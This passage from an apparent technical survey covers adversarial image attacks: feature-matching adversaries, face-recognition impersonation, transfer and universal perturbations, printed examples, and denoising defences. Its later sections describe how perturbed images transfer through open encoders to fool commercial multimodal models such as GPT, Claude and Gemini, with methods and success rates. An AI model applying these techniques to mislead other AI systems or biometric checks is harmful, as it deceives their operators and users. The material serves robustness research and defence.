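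A photograph can be recovered from its representation even though a quite different photograph can have nearly the same one. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* discusses this apparent conflict for SIFT and for label adversaries, and explains that the second photograph contains adversarial noise, which is very unlikely to occur in a natural image. Many images can share a representation, but a reconstruction method that favours natural-looking images will return the guide and not the perturbed source.

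### Two tests of whether the representation looks natural

A representation can be close to the guide's and still lie where no real photograph's representation would. Sabour and colleagues devised two tests for this based on the guide's neighbours among real images. They drew 15 reference points at random from the guide's 20 nearest neighbours. They kept the other five as examples of close neighbours and used the neighbours ranked 41 to 50 as examples of distant ones.

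The first test fits a Gaussian distribution to the reference points with probabilistic principal component analysis. This method finds the few directions in which the points vary most and treats variation in all other directions as a small amount of noise, equal in each direction. The test then centres the Gaussian on the guide. A point's score is its log-likelihood minus the guide's, so the guide scores 0 and every other point scores less. A point that strays from the guide in a direction in which the real images barely vary gets a very low score.

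The second test, angular consistency, makes no assumption about the shape of the neighbourhood. For a point z and reference points xᵢ, it computes

Ω(z, g) = average over i of (xᵢ − z)ᵀ(xᵢ − g) / (‖xᵢ − z‖ ‖xᵢ − g‖)

Each term is the cosine of the angle between two arrows to the same reference point, one from z and the other from the guide. From a point within a group, the other points lie in many directions, but from far outside they all lie in roughly the same direction. A distant z therefore gets a low score, and the guide itself gets 1.

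Feature adversaries passed both tests at FC7 and at the last pooling layer. The results were similar for guides from the training and validation images, so the effect does not depend on the network having been trained on the guide.

The tests are weaker evidence than they seem. The guide has the highest possible score on both, so the attack raises the image's scores just by moving it closer to the guide. The Gaussian test is more demanding, because even a short step in the wrong direction sharply lowers the likelihood. Sabour and colleagues left open whether a network could learn to detect feature adversaries.

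### Label adversaries keep more of the source

The Gaussian described label adversaries poorly by comparison. These adversaries have no guide, so Sabour and colleagues centred the distribution on each one's nearest neighbour among real images. They also counted the active units (those with an output above zero) that each kind of adversarial example shared with its source. The table gives the number of units active in both images as a share of those active in at least one.

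| Layer | Feature adversary | Label adversary |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolutional | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolutional | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

The effect of both kinds of attack grows from layer to layer, but a label adversary still shares most of its active units with the source image at the end of the convolutional layers.

Later measurements also place label adversaries part of the way between the two classes. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, made 500,000 of them from the ImageNet validation images, aimed at the ten least likely classes for each image. They compared the representations at the last convolutional layer of three networks. The average distance from an adversarial example to real images of its original class was 1.07 to 1.34 times the average distance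 within that class. Its average distance to real images of the target class was 0.73 to 0.80 times the average distance between the two classes. (Even a real image of the target class would not score zero on this second measure, because images of one class differ from each other.)

Dong and colleagues also studied single units in the network VGG-16, including one that appeared to detect birds' heads when they looked only at real photographs. This unit responded strongly to pictures of other objects perturbed so that the network labelled them as birds, but not to pictures of birds perturbed to get another label. They concluded that such units respond to patterns that help predict a class rather than to the object itself.

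*FDA* (Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu, 2019) reconstructed images from the deep layers of networks attacked with projected gradient descent. The reconstructions closely resembled those from the unperturbed photographs, even though the attack had changed the labels. An attack that changes the label can therefore leave much of the original content available to any other system that uses the same hidden layer.

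### Testing the linear explanation on hidden layers

Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. Sabour and colleagues reasoned that if this also explained feature adversaries, a linear approximation of the network should be enough to compute them. With J as the Jacobian of the layer at the source image, the approximation is

φₖ(x) ≈ φₖ(s) + J(x − s)

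They solved the original problem with this expression in place of φₖ(x), under the same limit on the pixels, then measured the distance between the resulting images and the guide in the real network. At FC7, the distance never fell below 80% of its original value, whereas the full optimisation reduced it to 12% with ε = 10. They concluded that the linear explanation may not account for feature adversaries.

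The ReLU explains much of the failure. A unit whose output is zero for the source has a row of zeros in the Jacobian, so the linear approximation predicts that it will stay at zero however the pixels change. But of the FC7 units that were active in the source or the feature adversary, only 12% were active in both. Matching the guide therefore means switching many units off and others on, which a linear approximation made at the source image cannot represent.

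The experiment therefore rules out a strong version of the linear explanation, in which a single linear function describes the whole layer throughout the allowed range of pixel values, but it doesn't show that a classifier's loss is far from linear over that range. To change a label, many small effects only have to add up to a large enough shift between two logits, so errors in individual activations may not matter. In a feature adversary, an error in any of the 4,096 activations adds to the distance from the target representation. The fast gradient sign method also does better at easier goals. On ImageNet, it often causes a misclassification but rarely makes the classifier predict a randomly chosen class.

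A gradient can still be useful for making feature adversaries if the attacker recomputes it after each small step, because the Jacobian changes as units switch on and off. Sabour and colleagues also tried a single step along the sign of the gradient of the distance to the guide. In the Gaussian test, the resulting images fit less well than those from the full optimisation.

### Networks with random weights

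Sabour and colleagues repeated the attack on two untrained versions of Caffenet to find out whether feature adversaries depend on what a network has learned. They drew the weights of both from the usual starting distribution, and in one they also made the weight vectors orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The table gives the average distance ratio at FC7.

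| ε (steps out of 255) | Trained | Random, orthonormal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The attack worked almost equally well on the trained network and the one with orthonormal weights. Sabour and colleagues inferred that the network's structure may be a significant factor.

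The result shows that feature adversaries can exist without training, so non-robust features learned from data can't be their only cause. But trained networks could have additional weaknesses. With ε = 10, the network with ordinary random weights kept more than twice as much of the original distance as the trained one. At the second convolutional layer, the ratio was 0.66 for the trained network and about 0.8 for both random ones. Matching a guide also means less in an untrained network, where nearby representations need not belong to similar objects.

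### Where the attack failed

The method was unreliable on small images and hand-drawn characters. It succeeded for some MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, but for others Sabour and colleagues had to raise ε until traces of the guide became visible. These images have far fewer pixel values to change. An MNIST digit has 784, compared with 154,587 in an input to Caffenet.

The optimisation also had trouble with a Caffenet that had been fine-tuned, after ImageNet training, to recognise the styles of Flickr photographs. It matched the guide's logits easily, but at FC7 it often stopped before it came close to the guide. Sabour and colleagues suggested that the fine-tuning had distorted FC7, so that distance there was no longer a useful measure of similarity. They left three other possible factors for later work: the network's depth, the type of image, and the size of the image area that each unit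 responds to.

### Faces and arbitrary targets

L-BFGS made the original attack slow. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) replaced it with simple gradient steps, in a method called layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS). The method divides the gradient of the squared distance by its largest absolute value, so that no pixel changes by more than one grey level per step, and it stops when the match is good enough. The target can be any vector of activations, including one that no single image produces.

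Matching another image's representation is useful for attacking face recognition systems. These systems often have to recognise people who were not in the network's training data, so they discard the final layer and compare representations. Rozsa and colleagues built such a system from the VGG Face network. It averaged the FC7 representations of up to 50 photographs of a person to make a template, and it accepted a new photograph if its representation was close enough to the template. They set the threshold so that one in 1,000 comparisons between different people would be wrongly accepted.

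They then perturbed photographs of 12 celebrities to imitate each of the 2,622 people in the dataset. Every attempt succeeded against the systems that compared representations, whether by Euclidean distance or by the angle between vectors. About 98.3% succeeded against the complete VGG Face classifier. The perturbations against the systems that compared representations were also less visible, according to a similarity measure designed to follow human perception.

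Rozsa and colleagues concluded that these systems are easier to attack than the complete classifier. The comparison depends partly on the threshold, because a stricter one would require a closer match, whereas an attack on the classifier succeeds when the target's score is higher than everyone else's. Feature matching also helped against the classifier. For 10 of the 12 celebrities, imitating the target's template at FC7 changed the image less visibly than aiming directly at the output probabilities.

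*Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models* (2019) also uses a guide image, in an attack on models that predict which parts of a picture attract attention. Matching 32 of the 1,024 feature maps, along with the final prediction, to those of the guide moves the predicted attention to the regions that stand out in the guide.

### Disrupting features without a guide

Ganeshan and colleagues wanted to destroy the source's content at every layer instead of imitating another image. Their Feature Disruptive Attack splits each layer's activations into two groups. High activations are those above the average across all channels at the same position in the unperturbed image, and the rest are low. The attack assumes that the high ones support the current prediction, and at each layer it increases

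log ‖low activations‖₂ − log ‖high activations‖₂

Raising this quantity weakens the evidence for what is in the picture and strengthens the evidence for things that are absent from it. The attack adds up the terms from all layers and keeps every pixel within ε of its original value.

They tested it on a captioning system built on Inception v3, whose builders had trained the network for another two million steps on captions. The attack used only the original ImageNet version. With an ε of 8 steps out of 255, it lowered the captions' CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, from 103.2 to 4.9. Captions generated from pure noise scored 2.8. Projected gradient descent on the label, with the same ε, lowered the score only to about 48.

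The Feature Disruptive Attack also pushed the original label further down the class rankings. On Inception v3 with an ε of 4, the label's average rank was 669 out of 1,000, compared with 92 after projected gradient descent towards the least likely class.

Matching features can also help an attack transfer to another network. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues minimised the distance to a target image's activations, using gradient sign steps with momentum, which averages the gradient over several steps. On CIFAR-10, a different network gave the target label to 75% of the examples made on the first, against 43% for the best label attack. Each pixel could change by up to 0.07 of its range, or about 18 levels out of 255. Success depended heavily on the choice of layer, with deep layers working best in one network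 and middle layers in another. On ImageNet, the same approach caused errors on 81% of images but produced the target label on only 2.6%. Inkawhich and colleagues attributed the low targeted rate to networks differing more in how they arrange the ImageNet classes than the CIFAR-10 classes.

### Image encoders in multimodal models

Feature adversaries became more important when language models began to accept images. In most such systems, an image encoder turns the image into vectors called embeddings, which the language model processes along with the text. These embeddings are internal representations, so an image whose embedding closely matches a guide's should make the model describe the guide. Many systems use encoders from the CLIP family, which are trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings.

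An attacker can fool a vision language model by computing gradients through its image encoder alone. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* by Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tested this on four open models, whose encoders held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. For each of 1,000 random pairs of images, the attack altered one image to minimise the squared distance between its embedding and that of the other, the target. With ε = 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255, the models described the target image in 2% to 41% of cases, and the best result at any ε was 47%.

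For three of the four models, quadrupling ε changed the success rate by only a few percentage points. This suggests that something other than the limit on pixel changes held the attack back, perhaps the optimisation, which ran for 50 steps. Zini and colleagues describe Phi-3.5-Vision, the model with the 2% result, as highly robust, but a stronger attack might succeed more often.

Pushing the embedding away from its original value, with no target, changed the description in at least 93% of cases on all four models. *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (2025) applies the same untargeted objective to models that locate buttons and other elements on a screen.

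The weights of commercial models are secret, so attackers match embeddings on open encoders and hope that the attack also works on the commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, cropped the source image at random at every step, enlarged the crop to full size, and raised the similarity between its embedding and the target's on several CLIP encoders. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the open encoders but the lowest success rate on the commercial models, apparently because it fitted details specific to the open encoders.

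Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, matched the image's overall embedding to the target's. They also grouped the embeddings of small patches into ten clusters and matched those to clusters in the target. During the optimisation, they varied the image's brightness and colour. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o rated the similarity between the model's descriptions of the perturbed image and the target at 0.5 or higher. With an ε of 16 steps out of 255, the average success rate was 75.0% on six commercial models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. In August 2026, the average on five newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, was 66.7%. In a smaller test, leaving out the patches lowered the success rate from 85.5% to 69.2%, so local detail accounts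 for much of what transfers to other models.

Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, returned to the question of whether a representation looks natural. CLIP embeds images and texts in separate regions, so pulling an image's embedding towards that of a text can take it out of the region where real images lie. They found that a closer match to the text did not always make the attack more successful. They added a term that keeps the embedding on the image side, and set its strength so that the perturbed images' average position along the line between the two regions matched that of unperturbed images.

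One captioning system described the target in 57.4% of cases with the term and 44.0% without it. A classifier that picks the class with the most similar text embedding gave the target label every time, with or without the term. This classifier only compares similarities, while a captioning system is trained to turn the embeddings of real images into words, so it may fail on an embedding in an unusual place. These attacks used an ε of 32 steps out of 255, more than three times the usual limit of Sabour and colleagues.

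Some encoders resist attacks better than others. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports attacks designed to make the open model LLaVA produce a chosen caption. With the original CLIP encoder, nearly all of them succeeded. Encoders designed to be more robust gave partial protection when ε was small, but at ε = 8/255 most attacks worked again. The paper's own methods suppressed the attacks even at that level, and the model still captioned images well.

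## Whether a perturbation works on other networks, on other images and through a camera

Attacks on commercial models depend on transfer, the success of an adversarial example against a network other than the one used to compute it. The second network may have a different architecture or different training data, and each case needs its own evidence. So does the claim that the same perturbation changes the labels of other images when added to them.

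A transfer rate should also be compared with a baseline, because every classifier gets some unaltered images wrong, and random noise of the same size as the perturbation causes a few more errors.

### The first measurements

Szegedy and colleagues first tested transfer between classifiers trained on the same MNIST digits. Examples made for their network with two layers of 200 units fooled the one with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, and the rate in the other direction was 6.6%. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than either perturbation, caused no errors in either network.

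Some of the other error rates are not evidence of transfer. The linear classifier with the strongest weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the examples made for the 100-unit network, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered digits.

To test the effect of the training data, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained two networks on the first half, one with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units and one with 123 and 456. They trained another 100-100 network on the second half. They perturbed the test digits to fool each network in turn, then repeated the test with the same perturbations enlarged to a root mean square of 0.1. The table gives each network's error rate.

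| Change to the test digits | Distortion | 100-100, first half | 123-456, first half | 100-100, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for 100-100, first half | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for 123-456, first half | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for 100-100, second half | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for 100-100, first half, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
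| Made for 123-456, first half, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for 100-100, second half, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations made for the 100-100 network fooled its twin only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for noise. Enlarging them by about 60% raised the error rate to 43%, while noise of that size caused errors only 2.7% of the time.

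Szegedy and colleagues correctly state in their abstract that the same perturbation "can cause a different network" trained on different data to err. But the smallest perturbations barely cross one network's boundary and usually fall short of another's, so the common summary that adversarial examples transfer is too strong for them. The paper also reports that the examples' effectiveness "decreases considerably" on networks trained on other data.

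The size of the perturbation matters just as much on ImageNet. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took 100 photographs that three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all classified correctly. They made untargeted adversarial examples for each network and tested them on the other four. When the root mean square change was between 1.2 and 1.6 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. When it was about 23, they classified only 5% to 39% correctly. With random noise of that size, the five networks classified 67% to 86% correctly.

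### The shared linear classifier

Goodfellow and colleagues used their linear account to explain why perturbations transfer between networks. If a network is nearly linear, a large enough perturbation raises its loss whenever it points even partly along the loss gradient. Many directions meet this condition, so a perturbation that fools one network has a fair chance of fooling another.

Different networks often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. To explain this, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same data. They argued that this classifier would have roughly the same weights whichever part of the data it was trained on, because learning algorithms generalise.

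"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether different classifiers make the same mistakes by making adversarial examples for a deep maxout network on MNIST and giving them to two shallow classifiers, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and radial basis function networks, the figure was 54.3%. Counting all the maxout network's mistakes, including those on images the other classifier got right, gives 54.6% and 16.0%, but these figures mostly reflect how often each classifier was wrong at all.

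The difference between 84.6% and 54.3% supports the hypothesis, though 54.3% is high for a network meant as the non-linear comparison, since choosing among the nine wrong digits at random would give 11%. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the radial basis function network also gave the same wrong digit as the softmax classifier in 53.6% of the cases where both were wrong, and inferred that it has a strong linear component itself. Another possible explanation is that some digits resemble each other, so any classifier that misclassifies one would tend to choose the same alternative.

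Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the hypothesis doesn't explain all the maxout network's mistakes or all those that transfer. Their test compared types of classifier, not training sets, and the results of Szegedy and colleagues fit less well with the claim that a network's weights hardly depend on which digits it was trained on. The enlarged examples made for the 100-100 network fooled a second network 98% of the time when it had the same training data, but 43% when it had different data. If the claim were right, the gap should have been smaller.

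Liu and colleagues computed the loss gradients of their five networks for the same ImageNet images. For every pair of networks, the average cosine of the angle between the gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular. This is a more direct problem for the idea that the networks all resemble one linear classifier, because their gradients should then have been much more similar.

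This result is stronger evidence against shared weights as an explanation for transfer than against linearity. If two losses were exactly linear and their gradients had a cosine of 0.02, a perturbation along the first gradient would raise the second loss by a fiftieth as much as the best perturbation of the same length. It could still fool the second network if it were large enough, and the perturbations that transferred well were about 18 times as large as those that didn't. The non-robust features found by Ilyas and colleagues could also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same faint patterns without having similar weights.

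### Why a chosen label rarely transfers

Targeted examples made for one of the five ImageNet networks almost always produced the target label on that network, but only 0% to 4% of the time on the other four. Increasing the distortion from about 23 to 31 steps didn't improve transfer to the other networks.

To find out why untargeted attacks transfer between networks more often than targeted ones, Liu and colleagues plotted the labels that five networks gave to points on a plane through one photograph. One axis was VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random perpendicular direction. The region with the correct label had a similar outline in all five networks, so a perturbation that left it in one network tended to leave it in the others. Farther out, the networks' labels differed. Each network also gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels anywhere in the plane, so a single gradient direction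 will usually miss the target class. The plots cover only one image, but they fit the transfer rates. An untargeted attack only has to leave a region that the networks share, while a targeted attack has to reach a region that may be in a different place for each network.

The wrong labels still agreed more often than chance would predict. When examples made for VGG-16 fooled two networks, both gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases. Some labels were especially common, but not common enough to explain this agreement. For example, each of four networks labelled between 8% and 15% of the images "jigsaw puzzle".

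Liu and colleagues made targeted examples transfer by attacking several networks at once. For k networks with output probabilities J₁ to Jₖ and a target class t, they minimised

−log(α₁J₁(x)ₜ + … + αₖJₖ(x)ₜ)

where the weights α add up to 1. They used four networks with equal weights and tested the result on the fifth. The target label appeared on 38% to 46% of the images when the fifth network was a ResNet, but on only 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. The ResNets had an advantage because two close relatives were always among the four attacked networks. Untargeted examples made in this way transferred almost perfectly, leaving the fifth network right on at most 6% of images, with a distortion of about 17 steps.

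The same images also fooled Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model, training data and labels were unknown to the attackers. Of the targeted examples made to fool four networks at once, 76% received labels unrelated to the true one and 18% received labels close to the target. For those made to fool VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Liu and colleagues judged by eye whether the labels matched.

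### Training a substitute

An attacker without a suitable network can train one by querying the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed that the attacker has a small set of images and can see only the label that the target gives each one. The attacker labels the images by submitting them to the target, trains a substitute network on the results, and then creates new images near the old ones:

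x + λ sign(∇F꜀(x))

where F꜀ is the substitute's output for the label c that the target gave x, and λ is a step size of 0.1. This moves each image in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, so the target's label there is informative. The attacker labels the new images, adds them to the set, and trains the substitute again. The set doubles each time, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Submitting random noise instead did not produce a usable substitute.

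To test the attack, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to the online service MetaMind, which trained a network on them and kept its architecture and weights hidden. The network was 94.97% accurate. They built one substitute from 150 MNIST test digits and another from 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad. With ε = 0.3, MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the fast gradient sign examples computed on the first substitute and 78.72% of those computed on the second. A perturbation of this size visibly changes a digit, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 had caused an error rate of only 5% in Szegedy and colleagues' 100-unit network.

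The substitutes classified only 81.2% and 67.0% of test digits correctly. On traffic signs, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy produced examples that transferred at least as well as those from more accurate ones. The attacker can use a poor classifier as long as its decision boundaries are in similar places to the target's. Papernot and colleagues also found that the choice of architecture had a limited effect. In one test at ε = 0.4, however, the success rate ranged from 43% to 76% and was highest when the substitute had the target's architecture.

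Attacks using a logistic regression substitute succeeded, after 800 queries, 96.19% of the time against an MNIST classifier trained on Amazon's service and 88.94% of the time against one trained on Google's. Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier was also a logistic regression, so the Amazon result involves transfer between two linear models. The method needs no gradients from the target, so it is also useful for testing defences that hide them.

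### One perturbation for most images

A perturbation that works on other images would save an attacker from computing a new one each time. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single vector v that changes a network's label k(x) for most natural images x:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

ξ is the maximum allowed size of the perturbation v, and δ is the share of images that may keep their labels. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images. Whenever an image x keeps its original label after v is added, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that alters the label, adds this change to v, and projects v back to the allowed size. It repeats passes through the set until the share of images that keep their labels is at most δ.

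Perturbations built from 10,000 training images, and limited to 10 steps out of 255 on each pixel, changed the predicted labels of 78% to 94% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, depending on the network. A perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, still changed the label GoogLeNet predicted for more than 30% of validation images. These rates include label changes on images that the network had already misclassified.

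Universal perturbations are much larger than those made for one image. An L2 limit of 2,000 is about 4% of the length of a typical image vector, while DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.27% on Caffenet. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that a 4% distortion is often slightly visible. But size alone does not explain their effect, because random vectors of length 2,000 changed only 10% of Caffenet's labels, compared with 85% for the universal perturbation.

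Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that the decision boundaries near different images face in similar directions. They computed the smallest perturbation that fooled the network on each of many images, scaled these perturbations to length 1, and found the 100 directions that captured most of their variation. A random mixture of these directions, again of length 2,000, fooled the network on 38% of new images, nearly four times the rate for an unrestricted random vector. The shared directions therefore explain part of the effect, and the rest comes from the algorithm's search for the best direction among them. The result fits Goodfellow and colleagues' view that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the image it is added to.

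A "universal" perturbation works across images, but not necessarily across networks. Universal perturbations made for one of six ImageNet networks changed 39% to 74% of the labels predicted by the others. The rates were highest between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19.

### Printed and photographed examples

An attacker who cannot alter the image file may still be able to alter what a camera photographs. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial examples for Inception v3 on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the images automatically, and classified them again. They held the phone by hand, roughly straight above the page, in normal indoor light. They did not account for the printer or the camera when computing the perturbations.

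The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that the network classifies correctly after a transformation, in this case printing and photographing. It counts only images that the network classified correctly before they were perturbed. The table gives the accuracy and destruction rates at ε = 16, with a different random set of 102 images for each method.

| Method | Adversarial file | Photo of unaltered image | Photo of adversarial image | Destruction rate |
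|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The fast gradient sign method was the weakest attack when the classifier read the image files directly, but the strongest after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that printing and photographing are more likely to destroy the finer changes made by the iterative methods. They concluded that an attacker using the fast gradient sign method could expect about two thirds of photographs to be misclassified. A fifth of the unaltered photographs were also misclassified, so the perturbation accounts for about 43 percentage points. At ε = 4, the least-likely-class method had almost no effect, with accuracies of 76.8% on unaltered photographs and 75.8% on adversarial ones.

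In separate tests on image files, changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative ones. Kurakin and colleagues also demonstrated transfer through a camera by fooling a phone app that used a different network, but they gave no success rate.

Photographs taken from straight above are an easy case because the viewpoint stays fixed. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that standard adversarial examples don't reliably work when the viewpoint changes, and describes a method that optimises the perturbation over a range of random transformations instead of one fixed image. The best-known example made with this method is a 3D-printed turtle that an ImageNet classifier consistently labelled as a rifle from different viewpoints.

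### Transfer to current multimodal models

Targeted transfer, which almost never worked from a single network in 2016, now often works on commercial models that accept images. Most of these attacks match features on open image encoders and use several networks at once, as Liu and colleagues did.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, noted that earlier attacks matched only the encoders' last layer. They compared how different encoders arrange the same 1,000 images, and found that some layers before the last in an open encoder resembled other models' encoders more closely than its last layer did. Their attack therefore matches several late layers. It also switches off random units during the optimisation and penalises perturbations that work much better on some encoders than on others.

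With three CLIP encoders, the attack succeeded in 77.1% of attempts on average against ten commercial models. Its success rates included 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. The strongest earlier attack in the comparison had a success rate 11.6 percentage points lower. More reasoning effort did not reliably protect the models and sometimes made the attack more effective.

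The attack by Li and colleagues, which had succeeded more than 90% of the time on older OpenAI models, had a success rate of only 29.1% on GPT-5.4 in the same tests. Nie and colleagues restricted every attack in this comparison to the same three encoders, so the result doesn't prove that newer models are more robust. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a higher success rate on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on the older Claude 4.6 (69.2%). But in *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), small GPT-5 models resisted altered pairs of images and texts better than small GPT-4.1 models did.

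Success rates also depend heavily on how closely the model's description must match the target. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that, at a strict similarity threshold of 0.9, its attack succeeded on 3.8% of attempts against GPT-5.4 and 12.1% against Claude Opus 4.6. Average similarity was 0.41 for GPT-5.4 and 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks often move a description towards the target, but they rarely make the model describe the image as it would describe the target.

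Transfer also remains asymmetric, as it was between the first MNIST networks. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) found that an attack that transfers well from one vision-language model to another may transfer much less well in the opposite direction.

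## Cleaning the image before it is classified

If an adversarial perturbation is a faint, unnatural pattern laid over an ordinary image, a defender could try to remove it before the image reaches the classifier. The classifier f would then receive g(x) instead of x, where g is a cleaning step such as a blur. This requires no change to the classifier and works on many existing adversarial examples.

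### Blur, noise and an autoencoder

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on four MNIST classifiers in December 2014. They made adversarial examples as Szegedy and colleagues had, but used one constant c for each network instead of searching for the best value for each image. Their perturbations were therefore somewhat larger, with a distortion of 0.084 for the network with two layers of 100 units, against 0.058 before. (They define distortion as the mean squared change, but their figures are only close to the earlier ones if they took the square root.)

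They first tried a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels in a small square around it, called the kernel. The table gives the error rates with no blur and with kernels 5 and 11 pixels wide.

| Classifier | Clean, no blur | Clean, 5 | Clean, 11 | Adversarial, no blur | Adversarial, 5 | Adversarial, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.8% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 99.9% | 43.5% | 62.8% |
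| Two layers of 200 units | 1.6% | 2.5% | 14.8% | 99.9% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| Autoencoder with 400 units, then softmax | 2.0% | 3.2% | 16.6% | 99.6% | 68.3% | 78.8% |
| Convolutional | 0.9% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 100% | 53.8% | 43.8% |

The wide kernel cut the convolutional network's error on adversarial images from 100% to 43.8% but raised its error on clean images from 0.9% to 4.0%. The other three networks did better with the narrow kernel on both kinds of image. No combination of network and kernel stopped more than about 57% of the adversarial examples.

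Gu and Rigazio also added random noise, hoping to move each image out of what they assumed was a small "blind spot", and averaged the predictions over 20 runs. This helped less. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the pixels and the hidden layers, the convolutional network correctly classified a little over 35% of its adversarial examples. The noise reduced accuracy on clean images by about as much as the wide blur did.

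An autoencoder worked far better. Gu and Rigazio trained one with three hidden layers to turn adversarial digits back into the originals and to leave unaltered digits unchanged. On new adversarial digits, it reduced the classifiers' error rates from nearly 100% to between 2.2% and 2.7%. An autoencoder trained on one network's adversarial examples also cleaned those made for the other networks, with error rates of 2.2% to 9.2%. Even an autoencoder trained only to remove Gaussian noise reduced the error rates to between 4.9% and 11.5%.

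### The cleaner becomes part of the target

An autoencoder followed by a classifier is just a deeper network, f(g(x)). An attacker who knows about the autoencoder can run backpropagation through both parts, and the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the pixels as

Jᵀ∇f(g(x))

where J is the Jacobian of the autoencoder. Gu and Rigazio computed new adversarial examples for the combined network, and these needed less distortion than before.

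| Classifier | Error on old adversarial examples after cleaning | Distortion to fool the classifier alone | Distortion to fool autoencoder and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units, then softmax | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

Their explanation is that the autoencoder learned without knowledge of the classification task, so it has more blind spots for that task. It was trained to give correct output only for original digits and old adversarial ones. Nothing in the training kept J small in other directions, so the autoencoder could turn a small change in its input into a larger change in its output. Fooling the convolutional network alone took a distortion of 0.095, while fooling the combined network took 0.038, which suggests that the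 autoencoder magnified some changes about two and a half times.

In the first column of results, f(g(x + r)) is usually correct for perturbations r computed against f. Robustness requires it to be correct for every r up to size ε, including those computed against f and g together. Even if a cleaner corrects every adversarial example in an existing collection, each original image can still have a new adversarial example that is closer to it than the old one. Gu and Rigazio concluded that a defence should increase the smallest distortion that fools the whole system. They designed the Deep Contractive Network, which is trained with a penalty intended to do this.

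### Cropping to the object

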